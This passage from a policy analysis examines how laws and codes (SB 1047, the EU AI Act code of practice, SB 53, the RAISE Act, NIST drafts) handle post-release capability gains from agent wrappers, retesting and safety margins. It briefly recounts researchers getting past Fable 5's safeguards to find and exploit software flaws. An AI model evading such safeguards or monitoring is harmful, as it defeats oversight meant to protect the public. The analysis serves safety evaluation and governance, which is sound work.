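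Critics also asked what would happen if someone combined a safe model with another company's dangerous one. The pair could cause harm that would be much harder to cause without a covered model, so the safe model might seem to have a hazardous capability. One critic thought patching such cases one at a time would never work. He proposed judging a release by its marginal effect, requiring the developer to ensure that it did not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire.

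This idea suits wrappers well because a tester can estimate the marginal effect by running an older public model in the same wrapper.

Choosing what to compare the release with is difficult. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with the models already available, and a 20% chance with either of two new ones. If both new models come out on the same day, each developer can argue that its own release made no difference because the other model was available anyway. Defenders of the bill wanted a way to hold at least one of them responsible. One suggestion was to compare each release with a world that contained only models without hazardous capabilities. Each developer would then be responsible for the rise from 2% to 20%.

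### From the committee to the veto

In June the Assembly committee removed the limited duty exemption from the bill. It accepted that the timing was confusing, and it also saw little sense in completely exempting some models when the bill assumed that every model above the compute threshold carried some risk. Its amendments required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol and assess the risks.

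The change extended testing to more models but removed the explicit allowance for later gains, because the "reasonable margin for safety" was part of the deleted definition of the exemption. The committee also deleted the clause about abilities that third-party experts could bring out.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed in August, defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, or combining it with other software. The bill required the developer's protocol to describe in detail how the developer's tests assessed the risks of such modifications. The tests also had to consider whether derivatives of the model, including the model inside someone else's wrapper, posed an unreasonable risk.

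A developer that ignored wrappers would therefore have broken the law. One that tried a single weak wrapper and described the attempt in detail might have satisfied that clause, but it would still have owed a general duty of reasonable care. A court judging that duty could have considered whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models. If every company had tested with weak wrappers, that comparison would not have counted against any of them.

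The final text also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause it. This exclusion would have applied to a wrapper that does the difficult part of an attack with fixed rules and would work about as well with any model. If the model and the wrapper were both essential, the developer would have remained responsible.

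Bustamante reports final votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

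Newsom did not mention post-training modifications, so his veto does not show that he thought allowing for them was unworkable. His point about small models strengthens the case for considering wrappers. The bill used training compute to determine which developers had to test, so a model below the threshold would not have had to be tested even if a good wrapper made it dangerous. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold, but the threshold would still have been based on training.

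### What binds developers in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is binding on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. Article 55 does not mention wrappers or safety margins.

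Those details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the code is voluntary and that companies that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on testing, and Meta is not on the list. A company that has not signed must still meet Article 55 but can show compliance in another way. However, the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

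CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. Three of its provisions concern wrappers.

### Foreseeable software and computing

Recital (b) says that the chapter covers providers of models, not AI systems, which are products built from models. But it adds that a risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture, other software that people may integrate the model into, and the computing resources available when it runs. These correspond to the wrapper H and the budget b in the earlier notation.

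A recital explains the purpose of a text and helps people interpret it, but it does not create a separate duty. Other parts of the chapter reinforce this recital. An appendix lists access to tools and computing power among possible sources of systemic risk. The provider must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains the provider's assumptions about how people will build the model into AI systems. A company could not satisfy these provisions by testing only the bare model.

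### The elicitation standard

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to mentioning wrappers. It requires providers to minimize the risk of under-elicitation using at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as adapting the scaffolding, tools and compute, improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model. The chapter defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a provider cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are equally weak. In this respect the standard is stricter than the one in SB 1047.

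The appendix then sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. Expected use covers products that the provider is planning or considering, as well as products that already use similar models, if the provider knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

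Under the code, the hypothetical company with the text-only assistant could not rely on the low score its model got when tested without a wrapper, even if it never planned to sell an agent. That is because people already run similar models in wrappers, and the company could hardly claim not to know this.

The requirement to match attackers resembles Redwood Research's "bounding adversary", a test team at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. To apply the requirement, a provider has to say who the attackers are. The chapter gives no figures for them, though it describes the outsiders from whom a provider must protect its model weights as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

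If a provider used the same description for its capability tests, outsiders could check whether its test team matched the attackers. Ten people working for three months put in 30 person-months. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and a team of five would put in about five person-months in that time. The team might still do better than the attackers because it knows the model and can use a version without safeguards, but the provider would have to argue this rather than assume it.

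The chapter also lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This exemption could let gains from a better wrapper go unnoticed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. But the Holistic Agent Leaderboard showed that changing the wrapper can reorder models almost at random on some tests, so equal scores in one simple setup are weak evidence of equal ability in a better one. The chapter partly allows for this by requiring a sufficiently wide margin for measurement error and by denying the exemption if the provider knows of a difference that would materially increase the risk.

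### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires providers to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk (the chapter's example is "capability improvements after the time of assessment"), about the assessment (one example is under-elicitation) and about the safeguards.

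These two examples match the two parts of the overhang in the earlier formula. The code therefore covers more than thorough testing, because even a provider that had found the best existing wrapper would still need to allow for better future ones.

The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number, unit, period or acceptable probability of error. In the earlier hypothetical, a model scores 40% against a threshold of 60%. A provider that expected later wrappers to add 8 points could choose a margin of 10 points, and the model would pass. An official who considered a 28-point gain plausible could argue that it should fail. The code gives them no way to settle the disagreement except by comparing their evidence.

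The regulator will at least see the disagreement, because the provider must give the AI Office a detailed justification that includes the provider's safety margins. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A sensible list might include a new wrapper that outperforms the provider's own by more than the margin. The public may learn much less, because providers have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

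### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers. The Commission can demand documents, test models or have others test them, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

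The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

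On September 11, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models in extreme cases. It would normally hold talks first, in which the provider could offer commitments. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

None of these steps has publicly settled which wrapper is good enough or how wide a margin should be. The AI Office's power to test models may do more to settle these questions than its requests for documents. If the Office ran a model in a better wrapper and the model scored much higher, it would have direct evidence of under-elicitation without having to argue about what "state of the art" means.

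The office may not have enough people to do this often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit, in a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. The office would then have to choose which models to test thoroughly.

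### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A year after the veto, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and mostly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. When the developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment.

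The law does not require companies to test with strong wrappers or leave a margin. It mentions combined software only in an exception for harm to which the model did not materially contribute, like the one in SB 1047. The exception implies that harm from a model and wrapper together can count if the model contributed materially. But a company could meet the disclosure rules by explaining that it tests each model in one simple loop.

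SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the state can enforce a specific commitment in that framework, such as a 15-point margin or a search through ten wrappers. A vague promise of "appropriate" margins is much harder to enforce. This gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, which the law does not require.

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying a model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. This would have covered fine-tuning and agent wrappers. The bill did not specify how much margin to allow for such changes, but describing only tests of the unmodified model would not have met the requirement.

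Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and it takes effect in January 2027. The amendments replaced the testing clause with a requirement to publish a framework, similar to the one in SB 53. As in California, the explicit reference to later modifications was dropped during negotiations. Companies can now comply with both states' laws more easily, but neither law sets a minimum standard of elicitation.

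### Federal guidance and pre-release testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on testing. Its AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, advises developers to consider how malicious actors could enhance a model, for instance with tools or further training. AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests, advises evaluators to choose the wrapper, tools and budget to suit the purpose of the test, and to report those choices.

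A developer could follow AI 800-2 closely and still test a model in a weak wrapper. The score would be clear, repeatable and useful for comparing models, but it might badly understate what an attacker could do. AI 800-1 does consider attackers, but it leaves the developer to decide how much effort to make. Neither draft gives a numerical margin.

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

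As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what wrappers or budgets its testers use or whether they allow for gains from later wrappers. The reasons for keeping a hacking wrapper's code secret don't apply to the general standard, such as the testers' spending limit and the kind of attacker they try to match. Without that information, developers cannot prepare for the test, and nobody outside the government can judge what a pass means.

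### Where "reasonably foreseeable" leaves the answer open

Much of the European standard depends on what a provider can reasonably foresee. SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. This test is easy to apply to wrappers that already exist. For example, the adapted ARC-AGI-3 wrapper did what OpenAI's own products already did, so a developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

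A requirement to foresee improvements is harder to apply to a wrapper that nobody has built, because the kind of improvement may be predictable when its size is not. Anyone could have predicted that people would give GPT-4 Turbo better tools for finding software flaws, but they may not have been able to predict that its score on buffer overflows would rise from 5% to 71%. If a provider only has to foresee the kind of wrapper, it can mention better tools in its report and allow a margin of 5 points for them. If it has to foresee the size of the gain, it needs a forecast, and there is little data to base one on.

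Recital (b) of the code is broader than the minimum requirements in Appendix 3.2. The recital covers software into which people "may" later integrate the model, while the requirements cover only products that the provider is considering and products that already use similar models. A new kind of wrapper built by an unrelated developer could therefore be foreseeable under the recital but fall outside the requirements. Only the margin would then account for it, and the code does not specify how large the margin should be.

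It is also unclear how likely a gain must be before a provider has to allow for it. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 15% chance that later wrappers will add 28 points. That gain is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, although it probably won't happen. The code defines elicitation as measuring the abilities that people can "likely" attain, which might let the provider ignore such a gain. But the code also endorses the precautionary principle and asks providers to extrapolate from research trends when they identify risks, which suggests the provider should allow for it. The precautionary reading is better for severe harms, because a margin that covers only the most likely outcome would be too small about half the time.

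The code also gives no end date for the forecast and does not specify whether to assume an ordinary customer's computing budget or a criminal group's. The choice of date or budget could determine whether a model passes.

The rule about existing products applies only to those "known to" the provider, so a company could benefit from not looking for others. The code limits this by requiring providers to gather outside information, for instance through web searches and market studies. A regulator could go further by publishing a list of wrappers that every provider is presumed to know about, and by specifying the attacker, budget and period that a forecast should cover.

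| Instrument | Strongest current wrapper | Foreseeable wrapper | Margin for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 text (never law) | Not by name, but it counted what outside experts could bring out | Yes, as a possible "posttraining modification" | Yes, a "reasonable" one |
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | No | Partly: tests had to address combination with other software | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | Not by name, but evaluations must be state of the art | Not by name | No |
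| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Close to it: state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches likely attackers | Yes, if "reasonably foreseeable" | Yes, with no figure |
| SB 53 (binding) | No | No | No, unless the company's own framework promises one |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (later amended) | No | Partly: tests had to address other software and added computing | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (binding from January 2027) | No | No | No, unless the company's own framework promises one |
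| NIST AI 800-1 (voluntary draft) | No | Recommends considering how attackers could enhance the model | No figure |
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | No, the choice depends on the test's purpose | No | No |
| US pre-release framework (voluntary) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

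## Testing again after release

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork in a long forecast by retesting a model after release. The developer runs the same weights on the same tasks in each new generation of wrappers, and restricts the model when its score nears the threshold. The forecast then has to cover only the months until the next test and the time needed to act on a bad result. This can work for a model hosted on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw.

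Redwood Research recommends dividing time into short periods. Within each period, testers would assume that wrappers and other methods do not change, and would choose a cautious test setup. They would test again when the methods improve.

### How a re-test works

The developer has to keep enough from the original test to repeat it, including the exact weights, a version without safety training, the tasks, the old wrapper and the logs. Testers first repeat the old test unchanged. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, something besides the wrapper has changed, such as the weights or a website that a task depended on. Testers then run the tasks in the newest wrappers and raise the budget to what the relevant attacker can now afford.

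Reusing the same tasks makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in the old wrapper and 50 of 100 in the new one. If the two sets of tasks were different, the 10-point gain would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be chance. With the same tasks, testers could count those whose result changed. If the model solved 14 tasks in the new wrapper that it had failed in the old one, and failed 4 that it had solved before, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the gain would probably be real.

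A re-test can start on a fixed date or after an event:

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | Many small improvements that nobody noticed separately | The full set of tasks in the best current wrappers |
| A much better wrapper appears | Memory, planning or error checking | Tasks that the model sometimes solved in the old wrapper |
| The price of running the model falls | The number of attempts an attacker can afford | The old wrapper with a larger budget |
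| A new tool appears | The information or actions open to the agent | Tasks that failed because the agent lacked them |
| Someone uses the model in a serious attack | The methods known to attackers | A reconstruction of the attack |

AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on a set of software tasks by about 25%, so a large fall in price can matter even if wrappers stay the same. On hacking tasks, however, it found that older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did, so a price cut alone is a weaker reason to re-test an old model. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an unofficial summary of that work, attributes the older models' plateau to poor planning and poor tracking of their own progress. A better wrapper might repair those weaknesses, which would make the extra tokens more useful.

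The developer of a hosted model sets its price, so it can test the effect of a price cut before making one. It also has the weights and the version without safeguards, so it is best placed to run most re-tests. Government institutes may know more about real attackers, and independent evaluators have less reason to hope for a low score, but both need the developer's cooperation to test a hosted model properly. Anyone can re-test an open-weight model without permission.

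### The EU code's provisions

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which also calls for a safety margin, has the most detailed rules on re-testing. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. The provider chooses and justifies the trigger points for these tests, which can be based on time, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the model's "affordances", including its access to tools.

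These light tests don't have to meet the code's standard for elicitation. A provider could run the same automated test in the same simple wrapper every month. If the model's weights stayed fixed, the score would barely change, even if other people's wrappers had improved a lot. A light test can detect scaffold overhang only if it uses a better wrapper or a larger budget than the previous test.

Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep gathering information about the model after release. The suggested methods include bug bounties, public leaderboards, and monitoring software repositories, known malware and online forums to see how people use the model. The provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't make them wait more than 30 business days to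 publish their findings. Outsiders may try a wrapper that the provider never considered, so this access could matter more for scaffold overhang than the provider's own light tests. The provider doesn't have to give this access for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

As noted earlier, the provider's report to the AI Office must list the conditions under which its case for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). If one of them occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report on the basis of a full assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still sound. The code gives other examples of grounds for an update:

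- the model gains access to more tools or more computing when it runs
- people build the model into other software in a materially different way
- a serious incident involves the model or a similar one
- better test methods appear, or new evidence suggests that the assessment was inaccurate

A new wrapper from an unrelated company could fall under several of these. The provider must complete the update before releasing a change of its own, but for outside developments it only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. A criminal group could use a new public wrapper in the meantime.

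Providers must also update the report every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

The code lists extra tools and extra inference compute among the ways a model's capabilities or affordances can change. This suggests that a provider can't claim the exception for unchanged capabilities just because the weights are the same. If it could, the exception would cover the models that scaffold overhang affects. Without running a test, a provider would also struggle to show that nothing had changed.

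Limiting the six-month cycle to the most capable models leaves a larger gap, because an older model can stay on sale for years after its successors surpass it and it leaves the cycle. The other grounds for an update still apply, but someone has to notice when one occurs.

### Triggers in company policies

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines wrappers rewritten between assessments. This criticism fits some company policies but is too broad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the company promises to repeat tests as a model "nears or completes training" and otherwise "may choose to reevaluate certain models". However, the EU code lists tools and inference compute as triggers for new assessments, and Anthropic's current policy calls for risk reports on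 all the company's public models at fixed intervals.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors track changes to the wrapper as well as the model. They acknowledge that this would produce false alarms, since many changes add little capability. A short screening run could filter out most of these before anyone pays for a full test.

A company can also change its promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify between 30% and 64% of the material changes, depending on how strictly one counts. On the strict count, they left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. AI models did much of the coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row. The figures also cover all kinds of commitment,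 not just re-testing. Still, a company could lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six without most readers noticing. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every change.

### How far ahead the forecast must reach

For a hosted model, let τ be the time between tests and δ the time from the start of a test until a restriction takes effect. In the worst case, a dangerous wrapper appears just after a test and stays in use for τ + δ. The developer should therefore act when

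S ≥ T − g(τ + δ)

where S is the latest score, T is the threshold, and g(x) is the gain that later wrappers have only an acceptably small chance of exceeding within x months.

In an invented example, the threshold is 60% and g grows by one point a month. The developer tests every six months and takes two months to run a test and respond, so it needs a margin of 8 points and should act at 52%. Testing every three months would let it wait until 55%. Cutting a month from the time it takes to test and respond helps as much as cutting a month from the interval between tests, because the margin depends only on their sum.

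If the same developer published the weights, the forecast would have to cover the whole period until attackers have something better. If that takes three years, the margin is 36 points and the developer should publish only if the model scores below 24%. A model that scores 40% would therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

Real gains may arrive in jumps. A single new tool could add more than 8 points at once, and a scheduled test would then detect the gain only after the model had crossed the threshold. Developers therefore need to retest after certain events as well as on set dates, and g has to allow for the chance of a jump.

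The shorter forecast is enough for a hosted model only while its weights are secure. If someone steals them, the developer can shut down its own service but not the stolen copy.

### Acting on a bad result

When a re-test produces a worrying score, the developer should repeat the test on new tasks and run an older public model in the same wrapper. Depending on how far it wants to go, it can then monitor use more closely, cap the tokens each account may use, block certain kinds of request, limit some abilities to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. A token cap works best against a wrapper that succeeds by making many attempts, and does little against one that needs only a few.

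The code sets out a similar sequence in Measure 4.2. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the provider must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. The provider may therefore have to act before the risks become unacceptable.

For an open-weight model, a bad test result is useful mainly as a warning. Software companies can fix the flaws the model can exploit, and other developers can reconsider publishing similar models. Under the EU code's definition, monitoring ends when the provider retires a model from the market, although people may keep using their copies for years.

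### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has shown that it can force a developer to take a hosted model offline quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals from both models. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply.

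The order was prompted by a finding from Amazon researchers, not by a new wrapper or a routine re-test. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right way to judge what it added.

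The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls. The models had been out for only three days when access ended, so customers had little time to become dependent on them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

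### Private wrappers and the gap between tests

Evaluators can run only the wrappers they know about, and a criminal group has no reason to publish its own. But if the model is hosted, every prompt the group's wrapper sends passes through the developer's servers. The developer can look for suspicious patterns and use the prompts to reconstruct part of the wrapper, although it can't see code that runs only on the group's computers. To do this, the developer has to keep records. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and said the policy had real drawbacks with customers. An attacker can make detection harder by spreading the work over many accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't see the prompts when people run their own copies.

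Providers may therefore first learn of a private wrapper through an attack. The EU code requires them to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Such a report is a good reason to re-test the model at once, though the attack has already done harm by then.

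Even a public wrapper can do harm before the next test. If tests run every six months and a response takes two months, a wrapper that appears at a random time will be in use for five months on average before a restriction takes effect. If its release triggers a test within two weeks, the delay falls to two and a half months. Temporarily limiting suspicious accounts during the test would reduce the harm further. For attacks that could kill many people, even a few weeks would be too long, so the safeguards have to be in place before the score reaches the threshold.

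### Worn-out tasks and old models

A set of tasks stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. AISI reports that in one of its sets of hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always solved the longest ones, which take an expert up to 12 hours. If a model scores 98%, a better wrapper can add at most 2 points, however much it would help on harder tasks. That may not matter for a threshold the model has already crossed, but testers could fail to notice that it is approaching the next one.

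Testers can add harder tasks and run both the old and the new wrapper on them. This gives them a new baseline, but they also have to decide what score on the new set corresponds to the threshold, and a developer could set that score conveniently high.

Leaked answers are less of a problem when retesting a released model than when testing a new one, because fixed weights can't learn from anything published after training. But an agent with a web browser might find the answers online, or a wrapper's author might write them into its instructions. Testers should check the logs for both.

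The computing for a re-test may be affordable. According to the unofficial summary, a run with 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and $60 at most. If a developer tested six models in three new wrappers, with five attempts at each of 100 tasks, the 9,000 runs would cost $90,000 at the average price and $540,000 at the maximum. Engineers would also need time to adapt the new wrappers to old models. The developer can save money by focusing on models near the threshold and checking the rest occasionally. It can also retire an old hosted model, since nobody can then run it in a better wrapper unless someone has stolen the weights.

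### Pressure to keep a model available

A bad result is more awkward for a company after release than before, because customers have built products on the model and it is bringing in money. In June, Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The objection was reasonable if weaker models could do the same work. But the number of users is a poor reason to keep a dangerous model available, since wide access can also mean more potential attackers.

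A company can reduce the pressure by deciding on its response before it knows the score. For instance, it could have an outside body run the test and commit to limiting hacking requests within ten days if the model solves more than 52% of the tasks. Partial restrictions are also easier to accept than withdrawal. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, describes a plan to release Astra broadly but restrict its full hacking power to a limited group of testers. A developer could apply the same restriction to a model already on sale.

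### Re-tests that changed a risk rating

No developer appears to have publicly raised a released model's risk rating because of a newer wrapper. The nearest case is the "Critical" hacking rating that OpenAI gave Astra before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, after a few days of new tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that rating. It was therefore pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. New evidence can evidently change a company's behavior within days, but OpenAI did not have to take anything away from customers, and it did not attribute the result to a better wrapper.

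AISI's reruns of older models with larger budgets come closer to a true re-test, since the weights stayed the same. Scores rose, but AISI was measuring performance, not deciding whether a model had crossed a developer's threshold. The lack of a public case may mean that gains after release have been too small to change a rating, or that few developers have looked, because they usually have a newer model to test by the time a better wrapper appears.
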